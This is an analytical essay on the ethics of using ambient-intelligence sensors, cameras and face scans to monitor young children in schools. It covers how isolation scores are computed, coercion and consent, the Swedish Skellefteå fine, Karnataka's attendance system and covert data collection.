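# The ethics of monitoring young children in schools with ambient intelligence

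## What ambient intelligence records about young children in classrooms

Ambient intelligence is sensing and computing built into a place so that it detects people and responds to them without their operating a device. In a school it usually means cameras, microphones or small sensors, either in the room or worn by the children, connected to software that infers what the children are doing, feeling or learning. Researchers and a handful of schools have tried such systems with young children, roughly ages 3 to 11, mostly hoping to show teachers what one adult in a busy room will miss. The ethical worry is that these children have to be in school, often cannot tell that they are being recorded, and are too young to give legally valid consent. How serious that worry is depends a good deal on what the equipment records and who can see the results.

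Ambient intelligence is an older idea than the current wave of AI. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001), a report for a European advisory group, described surroundings that recognise individuals and respond to them in a "seamless, unobtrusive and often invisible way". It presented this invisibility as a convenience. In one scenario, a business traveller walks into her hotel room and the lighting and temperature adjust to her. Invisibility has different implications in a classroom, because a five-year-old, unlike this adult guest, has not chosen to be there.

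Multimodal learning analytics is a research method that analyzes learning through several data streams at once, such as video, speech, position, gaze and heart rate. *The Scope of Multimodal Learning Analytics in K–8* (Caskurlu, Ocak and Dai, 2025) reviews studies of pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in the United States and the equivalent grades elsewhere (ages about 5 to 14). The devices used in these studies range from eye-tracking glasses to wristbands that measure bodily arousal. The method overlaps with ambient intelligence, because a single data stream is so hard to interpret that a classroom full of sensors nearly always depends on this kind of analysis. But it is also used outside ambient settings, as when a child wears eye-tracking glasses in a laboratory for half an hour.

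Ordinary CCTV stores footage without assessing any particular child, and nobody watches most of it unless something has happened. An ambient system computes something about every child all day, whether or not anyone has a reason to ask for it. The difference lies in the software, so a school can move from one to the other without buying a new camera. One study collected in *Artificial intelligence in classroom management*, by Fütterer, Goldberg and colleagues, uses a surveillance camera to take class attendance.

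Learning software records a narrower range of activity than room sensors do. A maths program logs what a child does on the tablet, such as time on a task, attempts and mistakes, and stops when she puts the tablet down, whereas room sensors also record snack time and quarrels.

A teacher's own observation is a closer comparison, since teachers also watch children and write things down. *Kid-Tracking Sensors May Not Be the Wildest Thing About This Montessori Model* (Noonoo, 2018) describes visits to Montessori schools where teachers kept paper charts of each child's engagement, concentration and interactions. But a teacher can attend closely to only one child or a small group at a time, and she doesn't write down most of what she notices. Sensors cover every child at once and keep the record, but that record includes much less of the context a teacher tends to have, such as why a child is having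 a bad week.

### One signal, from badge to decision

In a hypothetical class of 20 five-year-olds, a camera hangs from the ceiling, microphones stand on the shelves, and every child wears a location badge. At the end of each week, software gives the teacher ratings of each child's "engagement" and "social isolation". Researchers or schools have used each kind of equipment with young children, though seldom all of it together.

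The isolation rating starts with radio signals from tags the children wear. In the studies that Elbaum, Perry and Messinger (2023) describe in *Investigating children's interactions in preschool classrooms*, each child wears a vest with two small tags in the back, one on the left and one on the right, which together show which way the child is facing. Four receivers in the corners of the room pick up the signals, and a laptop calculates each tag's position from their angle and timing. In one test, the average error was within 20 centimetres. If the badges in the example class report once a second, a three-hour morning yields 216,000 positions. At this stage the record holds only badge numbers, coordinates and times, and the only people likely to open it are the technicians who maintain the system.

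The software then turns positions into features, which are quantities someone has chosen to compute. Here the features are the distance between two children and how squarely they face each other. Twenty children make 190 pairs, so the software computes about two million distances over the morning. Developers may look at samples of these, but the teacher almost certainly will not.

Elbaum's group then infers that two children are in "social contact" when they are closer together than chance would predict and turned to within 45 degrees of face to face. Two children who both love the sandpit will often be near each other even if they ignore each other, so the method compares their actual distance with the distance their separate habits would produce. Researchers studying a different classroom used a cut-off of three feet. Both choices are defensible, but they will not always give the same result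 for the same pair of children on the same morning.

Sound comes in at this stage too. Worn recorders show how often each child vocalises during contact, and Elbaum's group adds up the talk in both directions:

C_i = Σ_j (v_ij + v_ji)

Here v_ij is the rate at which child i vocalises to child j while the two are in social contact, and the sum runs over all the classmates. Network researchers call C_i the child's degree centrality. A child with a low C_i vocalises little to classmates during social contact, but someone still has to choose the threshold below which a child counts as "socially isolated". If the vendor flags the lowest tenth, two of the 20 five-year-olds will count as isolated every week, however friendly the class is.

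The teacher's display shows only a name with a score or a colour beside it, not this arithmetic. *Smart Classrooms* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an app that showed engagement as a traffic light, though it was for a Korean university class of adults, not children. Access beyond the teacher varies. Wildflower Schools, the Montessori network that Noonoo visited, restricted access to teachers and the development team, according to Quartz. An earlier project page, MIT Media Lab's *Proximity Networks*, describes a dashboard for teachers and parents. None of these accounts mentions a display for the children.

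Action is the last step, and a person normally takes it. The teacher might seat the flagged child beside a talkative classmate, ring the parents, ask for a psychologist, or do nothing. Most research doesn't reach this step. Of the 104 studies that Fütterer and colleagues reviewed, seven gave real-time feedback or information and two recommended specific actions.

Software produces the engagement rating in the same way, using video from the ceiling camera. It extracts head position, gaze direction and perhaps facial expression, and a statistical model trained on lessons scored by human raters converts these into an estimate of attention. When Patricia Goldberg and colleagues tried this on recordings of university students, the estimates correlated strongly with the human ratings, but the human ratings predicted the students' test results better than the estimates did.

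Most of the people with access to the raw record do not know the children. The teacher knows them but gets a score without the circumstances behind it. If she doubts the score, usually the only practical way to check it is to watch the child herself.

### What each sensor gives away

Sensors differ in how much they reveal and in how easily someone can link the data to a particular child, two differences that are easy to confuse.

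| Sensor | What it reveals | How easily it identifies a child |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Faces, posture, gaze, companions, crying, fights | Very easily; a face is enough |
| Microphone or worn recorder | Who talks, how much and in what tone; potentially the words, including talk about home | Easily, from the voice or from names spoken aloud |
| Worn badge or location tag | Position, movement, companions, time at each activity | Fully for anyone who holds the list of badge numbers, poorly for anyone who does not |
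| Low-resolution thermal array | Warm patches that show how many people are present and roughly where | With difficulty, unless children have fixed seats or the room is nearly empty |
| Floor sensor | Footsteps, paths, sometimes weight | Not from a single step; weight and gait may single out a child in a small class |
| Air or noise sensor | Carbon dioxide, temperature, humidity, loudness | Hardly at all, because the reading describes the whole room |

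The sensors at the bottom of the table are mostly harmless. Zhang and colleagues describe carbon dioxide sensors that control the windows, and a noise meter that lights a warning lamp when the class gets too loud. A school that only wants to know when to air the room doesn't need a camera, which is the simplest reason to treat the choice of sensor as an ethical choice as well as a technical one.

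However, even coarse hardware can be used to infer what is going on in students' minds. The Korean traffic-light app used thermal imaging and averaged the students' temperatures across the class. A teacher could not have picked out one student from the average, but the app still treated warmth as a sign of immersion in the lesson.

Badge data described as "anonymous" may still identify children to their school. Quartz reported that computers in the Wildflower system reduced the video to something like stick figures and attached each child's sensor number. A separate system then matched the numbers to the teacher's class list. This separation protects children from a stranger who steals only the video data. It can't hide them from the school, because the system was meant to tell the teacher about individual children.

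Microphones are probably the hardest sensors to limit to particular children. A recorder worn by one child also picks up everyone nearby, including any child whose parents refused consent. As of 2023, Elbaum and colleagues knew of no automated system that could accurately transcribe young children's speech on a large scale in noisy surroundings, and models trained on classroom speech correctly recognized about one child word in three. These errors give children little protection, because speech recognition keeps improving and a school or vendor that has kept the audio can transcribe it later with better software.

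### Three systems that children have worn

The Wildflower sensors grew out of a project at the MIT Media Lab. For *Sensei*, Saquib (2016) put small sensors in children's shoes, on landmarks around the classroom and on the lesson materials, and measured how close they were to one another. Teachers read the results on a web dashboard. Three Montessori schools were using the system at the time. Sep Kamvar, who supervised the thesis, had also founded the Wildflower network, which developed the idea further in a three-classroom pilot. In its announcement, *Supporting the art and science of Montessori with technology*, Wildflower Schools called the sensors "silent, unobtrusive and largely invisible" and looked forward to predictions about each child's future development.

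Wildflower Schools' *Learning from Our Sensor Technology* reports problems with the pilot, which lasted a few months. Teachers, who were already short of time, had to gather up the sensors every day and change the batteries every week. More seriously, nearness was a poor measure of learning, because a child can sit next to a tray of materials without touching it. Wildflower then explored computer vision, which could follow where children look and what they do with their hands. That may well have been the right engineering decision, but it meant using a more revealing sensor to make up for a weak inference. Anyone who starts with badges and finds them disappointing will face the same temptation.

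When Noonoo visited in 2018, the flagship school in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had cameras, and the children, aged two to six, wore matching green slippers with sensors in them. One teacher said she could not yet use a lot of the data. Quartz later reported that the project had four pilot classrooms, all in Cambridge, and had spent about $4 million, and judged it "more hope than reality". But it also reported that after the first pilot the teachers asked for sensors of their own, to see how they were dividing their time.

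There is much more research on LENA (Language Environment Analysis), a commercial recorder that fits in a pocket on a child's vest or shirt. The device costs $219 to $329, plus a subscription, and holds 24 hours of audio (Li, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood*). Its software estimates how many words adults speak around the child, how often the child vocalises, and how often child and adult take turns in conversation.

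Most preschool studies with sensors of this kind make only two to four recordings per classroom. Elbaum's group recorded one class every week for a year, following 13 children aged two and three, all with developmental delays, up to seven at a time. Another of its studies gathered over 600 hours of recordings from 29 children in classes that mixed children with and without hearing loss. The group also used location tags to map the conversations of 56 preschoolers in five classrooms, and found that autistic children could be cut off from their classmates' talk even in rooms designed to bring them together. Children who were more connected to others in these maps (higher "degree centrality") also had better language scores at the end of the year, after allowing for differences between the diagnostic groups. This is about the best evidence available that a measure of "isolation" can track something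 that matters to a child, but a correlation in 56 children cannot establish that being left out of conversation held back anyone's language.

LENA's counts are decent approximations. In preschool recordings, it agreed with trained listeners 86 to 89 percent of the time on whether a child or an adult was speaking. It is less accurate at counting conversational turns, and in home recordings the correlation with human counts was only 0.57. These errors matter less in an average over many children than in a judgement about one child.

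*A Novel Data-driven Approach to Examine Children's Movements and Social Behaviour* (Nasri, Tsou and colleagues, 2022) reports on 150 children at two Dutch special-needs primary schools who wore sensor belts during outdoor breaks. The children were 5 to 15, so some were older than the age group this report covers. Each belt carried a GPS logger, a motion sensor and a proximity tag that registered other tags face to face within about a metre and a half. The researchers wanted to study the playground as much as the pupils. They found, for example, that children gathered at a metal slide on the morning it froze over but had left by lunchtime.

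Other findings were about individual children. The belts showed a few children wandering into forbidden areas, which surprised their teachers. They also showed one autistic child staying close to the school building, away from the crowded areas, and another child playing alone in the sandpit. Nasri and colleagues could not tell why the child in the sandpit was alone, and they note that a child alone might be lonely or content, whereas the software in the example class would already have labelled that child.

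### How far it has spread

As of late 2026, systems that infer engagement or isolation in young children are still used mainly in research and pilots. In July, EdTech Magazine's *Can Ambient AI Make Classrooms Smarter?* (2026) described ambient AI in American schools as at an early stage. Narmeen Makhani, a consultant interviewed for the article, expected more pilots over the next two to five years, but expected privacy, procurement, training and trust to hold back wide deployment. The uses under discussion include flagging social isolation, so the invented class is close to what the trade press describes.

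Research on this age group is also thin. Caskurlu and colleagues found only 14 studies from 2011 to 2023 that involved kindergarten-to-eighth-grade pupils and used the term "multimodal learning analytics." A broader review by Memari and Ruggles (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Elementary STEM Education*, covered 258 studies of AI in elementary science and mathematics teaching. Computer vision accounted for 8 percent of them and multimodal sensing for 6 percent, while tutoring programs made up nearly half. Funding continues, however. In *New AI-Powered Sensors Could Tell Teachers What's Really Going on With Students*, Will (2023) reported that the US National Science Foundation had granted Michigan State University $600,000 to test worn sensors that register children's location, orientation, movement and speech.

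Facial recognition has moved from trials to routine use in schools, chiefly to take attendance and control entrances. *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, a map that the campaign group Privacy International published in November 2026, cites reports of its use in nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia. A Texas school district uses it at 32 entrances. The Indian state of Karnataka plans an attendance system for more than 52,000 schools, while New York State has banned the technology from schools. These figures cover pupils of all ages, and most of the systems do the simpler job of identifying a child, whereas the one in the example class assesses how a child is doing. Even so, the cameras and identity software they put in place provide much of what an engagement score would need.

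Fütterer and colleagues offer the broadest view of how the people building these tools think about ethics, in a review of 104 studies of AI for classroom management published up to March 2022. The subjects ranged from schoolchildren to university students. About three quarters of the studies aimed the technology at students, and the most common targets were behaviour, attention and attendance. Twenty-nine of the systems ran live. Eighty percent of first authors came from science and engineering departments and 9 percent from education departments.

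In the review, only 21 of 104 studies (20 percent) discussed ethics or data security, though its headline figure is 22 percent. Fourteen studies, or 13 percent, reported any measure to protect privacy, such as limiting video or deleting the database afterwards. None of the studies from before 2019 raised the subject, which suggests at least some progress. The search ended before the boom in generative AI, so current practice may be better.

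Ethics reporting was better in the smaller group of studies with younger pupils. Caskurlu and colleagues found that seven of these 14 studies explicitly described ethics or transparency. Six of the seven reported approval from an ethics committee, and two described informing the participants, their parents or guardians, and their teachers about the research.

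## Coercion: unequal power and compulsory attendance

Two of those studies informed parents, but that is not much use to parents unless they can also refuse. If a school asks 20 families to let their five-year-olds wear badges, all 20 may well sign. Whether their signatures justify the monitoring depends on what a family would have lost by refusing. Even if the form was clear, the school has coerced a family that signed to avoid losing something it had a right to keep.

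### Threats, offers and what a child is owed

Most recent philosophical work on coercion goes back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Roughly, on his account, one person coerces another when he tries to stop her from doing something by threatening her with a bad consequence if she does it, and she refrains at least partly to avoid that consequence. As E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* explains, a threat must succeed to count as coercion, so a family that acts despite a threat has not been coerced.

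Coercion then depends on whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. A threat proposes to make someone worse off if she refuses, while an offer proposes to make her better off if she accepts. "Worse off" is relative to what philosophers call a baseline, and one candidate is the normal and expected course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer.

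A further difficulty is that a school can change what is normal. Suppose a school has scanned every child's face at the classroom door for three years. It tells a new family that their daughter can come in once her face is on file. Measured against the normal course of events at that school, this is an offer, even though the girl already had a right to come in. Nozick recognized this problem and gave the example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does as he asks.

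In his 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline, which compares a person's situation with what the person is owed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought several baselines were useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. In a school, the issue is whether somebody's agreement can justify what adults do to a child, and the moral baseline seems right for that. Coercion, then, is getting people to agree or comply by making refusal mean the loss of something they are entitled to. These entitlements include legal ones, such as a school place, and moral ones that appear in no statute, such as comfort after a fall.

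Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) describes the idea that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom. If that is right, the entitlement-based definition of coercion already contains a moral judgment. Someone who argues that scanning is coercive because children are owed a place at school without being scanned has assumed what is in dispute. The best way to avoid this is to rely only on entitlements that people already accept for other reasons, such as lunch, help with reading or a turn on the swings.

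Much of the pressure on parents to sign consent forms is not coercion in this sense. A teacher might send a third reminder, or tell a hesitant father that everyone else has signed. This may be bad behaviour, and it may make his consent less meaningful, but he loses nothing he is owed if he doesn't sign.

Dependence is also different from coercion. A four-year-old needs an adult to open her lunchbox and find her other shoe, but nobody has threatened her. Dependence does make people easier to threaten, and the threat may not even have to be spoken. A mother who relies on the school for her son's speech therapy can worry about losing it even if the head teacher never suggests that she might.

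Legitimate authority differs from both because the person who has it does not need agreement. If a teacher has the right to order her class to put on coats, she can keep a coatless boy indoors without depriving him of anything he was entitled to in the circumstances. So when a school orders children to wear sensors without asking anyone, the question is whether it has the right to give that order.

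### Who can afford a refusal

Accounts of coercion in Nozick's tradition focus on the person who receives the threat and how it changes her situation. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), Anderson contrasts them with accounts that focus on the coercer. Focusing on the coercer is useful in schools, where people rarely make open threats but some hold a good deal of power. A power asymmetry is a relation in which one side can decide much of what happens to the other and loses little if the other refuses. Classroom sensing involves at least three such asymmetries.

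Adults decide where a child sits, when she eats and whether she may go to the toilet, so a teacher can put a sensor on her as part of the morning routine. Few three-year-olds will hear "Shall we put your vest on?" as a question they can say no to. The vests that Elbaum's group used carry their tags in the back, where a small child cannot easily reach them.

Schools have more power than families when they ask for consent. The school writes the form, sets the deadline and decides what happens to children whose parents do not reply. It also writes the child's reports and has a large say in who gets extra help. If one family in 20 refuses badges, the school loses only a twentieth of its data, while each family that refuses may lose some of the teacher's goodwill. That loss, or the fear of it, is enough to make parents sign. Privacy International argues that this imbalance undermines real choice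 for parents as well as for pupils.

A little arithmetic shows how to look for this. Suppose one family in ten would turn down badges if refusal were free, and that families decide independently. The chance that all 20 families in a class agree is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percent. For five such classes together it is about 0.003 percent. Families talk to one another, so the real odds are less extreme, and in some places hardly anyone would object in the first place. Still, a head teacher who reports that every family in the school has agreed should probably be less reassured than she is.

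The vendor knows how its software decides that a child is "socially isolated", while the school has only seen a demonstration. The vendor may also be able to change the threshold in an update, or write terms that let it keep the recordings. Leaving becomes expensive for a school that has trained its staff and stored two years of records, but a vendor with hundreds of customers loses little when one school leaves. A state government that commissions its own software, however, can dictate terms to the vendor. At Wildflower, the Montessori network, one organisation ran both the schools and the sensor project, so there was no outside buyer to negotiate terms.

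Teachers are not always free to refuse either. Privacy International points out that fear of losing their jobs can pressure them to accept facial recognition, including its use to monitor them. The teacher who fastens the badge may therefore have doubts that they did not voice.

### When agreement is not enough

The case against relying on agreement has four steps:

1. Agreement justifies recording someone only if she had an acceptable way to refuse.
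2. Compulsory schooling takes away the most obvious way, which is to stay away.
3. Refusing while staying in school carries costs.
4. So the agreement of children or their parents cannot by itself justify the recording.

For agreement to be valid, the person asking must not make refusal mean the loss of something owed. This condition is narrower than the opening premise, that valid agreement requires an acceptable way to refuse, and much easier to defend. A patient with a burst appendix has no acceptable way to refuse surgery, yet nobody thinks her consent is worthless. The surgeon did not cause her condition, whereas a school that makes a child's place in the classroom depend on wearing a badge has created the bad alternative itself and could remove it by teaching the child without one.

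Most children of primary age have to attend school, although many countries allow home education and parents with money can pay for another school. These alternatives are little help to a family where both parents work, or in a village with one school. Even when a family can afford to leave, a parent who objects to a classroom microphone should not have to take her daughter away from her friends to avoid it.

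Preschools are a harder test for the coercion argument, because in many places no law requires children to attend them. The argument should concede that parents are not coerced when they choose a preschool with sensors over one without them that has an open place at a similar price and distance. But many families have no such alternative. If the nearest other preschool has a year's waiting list and a mother starts work on Monday, she will agree to the sensors, because the preschool has about as much power over her as a compulsory school would. In either case, attendance is compulsory for the child once her parents have chosen the preschool.

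Refusing monitoring within a school does not have to disadvantage a child, and how much it does depends on the school. At worst, a child without a badge sits out the activity, while at best she does everything her classmates do and only her data is missing. A school can get close to the best case with badges. This is much harder with cameras and microphones, since keeping a child out of the picture usually means keeping her out of part of the room, and worn recorders pick up whoever is nearby.

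This argument seems not to apply if a school lets families refuse without any disadvantage, because their consent would then seem as valid as anyone else's. A school in northern Sweden tried roughly this.

### Skellefteå, 2018 to 2021

In the last quarter of 2018, Anderstorp upper secondary school in the municipality of Skellefteå tested ways of taking attendance automatically. The school ran the project, called Future Classroom, with Tieto, a Nordic software company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Facial Recognition Technology Creates a Fine Mess in Sweden* reported that the methods included tags, smartphone apps and facial recognition. The pupils were well above the age of the children in the example class.

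The fullest account is the regulator's own, in Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019). For three weeks a camera filmed 22 pupils as they walked into a classroom, and software compared the pictures with images of their faces that the school had registered beforehand. The system stored the face images and the pupils' names on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cupboard. The municipality's school board said that taking the register by hand used up ten minutes of every lesson and that the technology would save the school 17,280 hours a year. (Ten minutes for 22 pupils is about 27 seconds each, which seems slow.)

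The board had been careful about consent, by ordinary standards. Parents or guardians received information about the purpose and gave explicit approval. Pupils could decline to take part, in which case teachers would record their attendance in the usual way. Pupils could also withdraw at any time.

Datainspektionen, Sweden's data protection authority, rejected the consent anyway. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as freely given, and its preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the person and whoever processes the data, especially a public authority. Datainspektionen concluded that it therefore had to consider the relationship between the parties as well as the choice on offer. Pupils depend on their school for grades, study grants and education, and so for their chances of later work or study. Attendance control is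 a one-sided measure that matters a great deal to the pupil. Datainspektionen held that consent could not be a legal basis in that setting.

The regulator's reasoning does not mention any negative consequence of refusing, and it does not rest on compulsory schooling. Upper secondary school in Sweden is voluntary, although pupils who enrol have a duty to attend. The pupils' dependence on the board was enough to make consent invalid. This standard is stricter than the definition of coercion above, because the regulator applied it without finding that the board had threatened anyone. It is best read as a rule for cases where outsiders cannot see what a family feared. Nobody can check whether 22 sets of parents privately worried about grades, so the school may not rely on their signatures.

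Datainspektionen's objections went beyond consent. It accepted that schools have a legal basis for keeping an attendance register, but found no explicit legal support for using biometric data to do so. It judged the method disproportionate because a school can take attendance in less intrusive ways. It also found that the board had neither made a proper impact assessment nor consulted the authority beforehand. The board's own risk assessment relied on the supplier's description of how the system would handle the data, an example of the vendor's advantage, and concluded that the sensitive data called for no special risk assessment.

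The fine was 200,000 kronor, about 20,000 euros, out of a possible 10 million kronor. *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019), by the authority now called IMY, describes it as the authority's first fine. The small number of pupils and the short trial counted in the board's favour. The authority also formally warned the board because it was considering further use. MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021) reported that the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm rejected an appeal in June 2021 and agreed that the consent was not voluntary. One further appeal, to the Supreme Administrative Court, was still possible.

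Much of this also applies to far younger children. Five-year-olds have no study grants to lose, but they depend on school for more of each day, and their parents depend on it too. Guardians had already signed the consent forms in Skellefteå, so having an adult sign for a five-year-old doesn't solve the problem. If anything, the older pupils were better placed, since a 17-year-old can complain to a newspaper, and Datainspektionen first heard of the trial through the media.

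The decision still leaves room for some consent in schools. Datainspektionen cited a Swedish government inquiry which thought consent could be suitable for school photographs, including pictures that show parents what goes on in a preschool. The case concerned biometric identification, to which the GDPR gives special protection. The authority did not consider software that rates engagement or isolation, and a numbered badge that records positions may not fall under the same rule. Part of the problem was the lack of a specific law, which a parliament could in principle pass. But the decision rejected consent as a justification in this case, which is enough to show that a school cannot settle the matter with a consent form.

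### Karnataka's face scans and the midday meal

Karnataka, a state in southern India, has instead made face scans compulsory. Its system, Nirantara, is an app on the teacher's phone. Before the launch, Deccan Herald reported that the app would let a teacher record attendance for a class of 50 within a few seconds and would connect to the Students Achievement Tracking System, the state's pupil database. Officials wanted accurate attendance figures partly to study welfare schemes such as the free midday meal.

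The state government disowned the plan in June 2025 after objections about privacy, according to *Karnataka scraps facial recognition plan for govt school attendance* (Shivani, 2025). But *Karnataka govt makes face recognition attendance compulsory in schools* (Bhatkallys, 2026) reported that the education department ordered it the following February, for teachers as well as pupils. The government launched the system on 1 June 2026 after a trial in one district. *Karnataka launches 'Nirantara' AI-based facial recognition attendance system for schools, PU colleges* (Sundararajan, 2026) reported that it would be compulsory from the 2026–27 school year in government and government-aided schools, including primary schools.

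On 2 September 2026, a state minister said that facial-recognition attendance was already running in Karnataka's government schools, though Privacy International still described it as planned that November. He also ordered it for the municipal schools of Bengaluru, the state capital, according to Sahil Online's *بنگلورو کے بلدیاتی اسکولوں میں چہرہ شناسی حاضری نظام*. It is unclear whether the order covers the 94 nurseries among the city authority's 175 institutions. West Bengal is due to introduce biometric attendance for pupils and teachers in all government schools on 2 January 2027, the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam reported in November 2026.

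Whether this is coercion depends on what happens at lunchtime to a child without a scan. Privacy International says the link to the meal records makes a child's lunch "conditional on a face scan". Indian newspapers are less definite about this. In June 2026 the Kannada-language newspaper Udayavani ran a headline announcing face recognition three times a day to stop fraud in the meal scheme. The next day, Madhyamam described strict rules against false registration and action against teachers who report false numbers. None of these accounts describes a child going without lunch because of a missing or failed scan.

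Denying lunch to a child who has no scan is clearly coercive. India's National Food Security Act of 2013 covers the midday meal, as IAS Gyan's *MID DAY MEALS* notes, so the state owes it to her. A government cannot turn something it already owes into an offer by adding a condition, even if officials describe the meal as a free benefit. The stakes are high for many families. In August 2024, Karnataka's school food scheme reached 4.8 million pupils, nearly 94 percent of those eligible, according to South First.

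If instead every child gets lunch whether or not they are scanned, and the scans only check the totals that schools report, then no child loses a meal by refusing, and the link to the lunch records is not coercive. The scan itself is still compulsory. Since no one claims that families agreed to it, any defence of it has to justify the state's authority to require it.

In an intermediate arrangement, every child eats but the state pays the school only for the children whose faces it has scanned. Karnataka may not work this way, but a government could easily create such a scheme by accident. No rule would threaten the child, but a teacher who had to find an unscanned boy's lunch elsewhere, and who risked discipline if her numbers did not match, would have a strong reason to press his parents to agree to the scan. Under the definition used here, that is pressure, and it becomes coercion only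 if someone withholds the food. This verdict may be too lenient, because the state would have made the teacher bear the consequences of the boy's refusal. An account of coercion centred on the coercer would start with the state's conduct rather than the teacher's.

Adults also commit the fraud that the scans are meant to stop. The Azim Premji Foundation, a charity that helps pay for eggs in Karnataka's schools, inspected 762 schools and found that 568 were not providing eggs as the scheme required, according to Asianet Newsable's *Azim Premji Foundation flags lapses in Karnataka school egg distribution scheme*. Some gave bananas instead on certain days, in a few cases with parents' consent. A face scan can show that a girl was in school but not whether she got an egg.

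In response to privacy concerns, the state says it will encrypt each image and turn it into a code that nobody can reverse, according to Privacy International's *Classrooms to be fitted with AI face-recognition to track student attendance*, though critics dispute that this is enough. Even perfect encryption would only protect the data from thieves, and would not help a family that wants to refuse. *Automating Exclusion* (Kishwar and Goyal, 2026), an article on face recognition and the right to food in India, addresses this problem more directly. It argues that the state should guarantee entitlements offline, and write remedies for excluded people into law, before it enforces such requirements. Guaranteeing lunch to children who are not scanned would remove the threat of losing a meal, whatever the software did. This would matter even more for the youngest children, since a Karnataka minister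 has said that the meals will extend to kindergarten classes, as Deccan Herald reported.

### Schools already compel a great deal

Schools record a six-year-old's attendance without asking her or her parents for consent. They also make her learn subtraction, take reading tests and sit apart from her best friend without her consent. Nearly everyone accepts that schools may compel these things, so it seems arbitrary to require free consent for a monitoring badge that bothers her less than a spelling test does. The fact that she can't refuse the badge doesn't answer this objection, because she can't refuse the spelling test either.

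Regulators do not always require consent for cameras. In 2023 the Swedish authority that had fined Skellefteå found that preventing fires justified some daytime camera surveillance at a Stockholm school (EDPB, *Camera surveillance during daytime is justified at Swedish school to prevent fires*, 2023). It still fined the city over the case.

A better reply starts from the reason schools have authority. The state may compel children to attend because they need an education, and a teacher may give orders in the classroom because she could not otherwise teach 20 children or keep them safe. Her authority extends only as far as those purposes require. She may make a boy read aloud to the class but not wash her car, even though she has the same power over him in both cases.

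On this view, a school may keep a register because it cannot look after children without knowing who is in the building, and it may give reading tests because teachers have to know who can read. Scanning faces to fill in the register is already doubtful. The Skellefteå decision fits this view, since the duty to record attendance gave the school a basis for keeping a register but not for using any method it liked. Using children's voices to improve a company's speech recognition is outside the school's authority. Even if the work is useful, it isn't part of teaching those children, so the school has no right to make them take part.

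The weak point in this reply is the word "require", which probably can't have a fixed meaning here. A strict reading would forbid school uniforms and sports day, since children can learn without either, while a loose reading would allow anything that might help somebody learn, which vendors can claim of any sensor. The material that Datainspektionen cited from the drafting of Sweden's data protection law suggests a sliding standard: the more serious the intrusion, the more precise and foreseeable its legal basis must be, and a significant intrusion that amounts to surveillance or mapping of someone's personal circumstances needs specific support in law. The same idea works for school authority in general. A school needs only a modest reason for a rule about shoes, but it must provide a very good one for keeping a running record of whom a child plays with, talks to and avoids. Whether the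 reason for any system is good enough is a question of proportionality, to be judged use by use.

The same principle can also permit sensors that a child doesn't want. If a four-year-old has seizures and a wristband reliably detects them at nap time, a preschool's duty to keep her safe may justify the wristband even when she complains about it. The isolation rating has no comparable justification so far. Teachers seated lonely children beside talkative ones long before badges existed, so a school that wants to make badges compulsory would have to show what its teachers cannot do without them.

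## Covert collection: when children and families do not know

Collection is covert when the people it records do not know about it or could not reasonably notice it. Motive doesn't matter under this definition, so a school can collect data covertly through carelessness. Families must know about monitoring before they can freely refuse it, but Privacy International reports that they often learn about facial recognition only after a school has installed it.

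### Four ways of not knowing

If a head teacher hid a microphone behind the books in a classroom of 20 five-year-olds because she expected parents to object, everyone would call the recording covert.

Recording is also covert when a school has no intention of hiding it but fails to mention it, as might happen when a new camera comes with a microphone. Parents can't tell by looking at a camera whether it records sound, so a parent who sees one knows at most about the pictures. Each function, whether sound recording, face matching or engagement rating, therefore needs its own test of whether people could know about it. Partneri Srbija's *Upotreba kamera sa mikrofonom u javnim prostorima od strane javnih institucija* (2026), a legal analysis by a Serbian civil-society group, takes this view of cameras with microphones in schools and hospitals, arguing that people should know in advance whether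 a camera records sound and that silence on the point undermines transparency.

In another school, every parent gets a clear letter about the microphone, but nobody tells the children. The recording is then covert towards the children, even though their parents know about it. Adults can explain some of this to a five-year-old ("this box remembers what we say"), and a school that doesn't try leaves her knowing less than she could. The term "covert" isn't useful for babies, because they can't understand any explanation. Nobody calls a baby's vaccination covert, for example.

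Finally, collection can become covert without anyone deciding that it should. A school may tell everyone about the recording in September, and by March nobody thinks about it. Forgetting alone doesn't make the recording covert if the notice is still on the wall and somebody can explain it. But a boy who joins in January never heard the announcement, nor did the supply teacher, and a girl who heard it at three is unlikely to remember it at six. A fair test is whether a visitor who asked what was recording in the room would get a full and true answer. The collection has become covert if the staff no longer know enough to give one.

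Real cases can fall between these. In August 2026, *We felt blindsided* (Anglin, 2026) reported that the Fort Worth school district in Texas had put web cameras in certain classrooms at its lowest-performing schools. The pupils may have been older than 11. Some families said they heard about the cameras only after the school year had started. The district defended the cameras. If the families are right, the notice ended the secrecy but came too late for anyone who would have objected or looked for another school over the summer.

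### Equipment designed to disappear

Ambient intelligence tends to be covert because its designers wanted people to stop noticing it. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, set out much of the idea in a 1991 essay, *The Computer for the 21st Century*, which begins "The most profound technologies are those that disappear." He meant that people stop noticing what they have learned well, as an adult reads a street sign without being aware of it. He was not recommending concealment. He also worried about privacy, and warned that rooms full of networked computers able to sense people could make earlier totalitarianism look like anarchy.

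The European advisory group behind the 2001 scenarios listed very unobtrusive hardware among the technologies ambient intelligence would need. It also wanted ordinary people to have an off switch within reach.

Weiser describes an adult who has stopped noticing something she once learned, but a five-year-old never learned it. The usual remedies for adults are a notice on the door, a privacy policy or a small red light, which all depend on reading or on knowing what the light means. If there is an off switch, the child does not control it.

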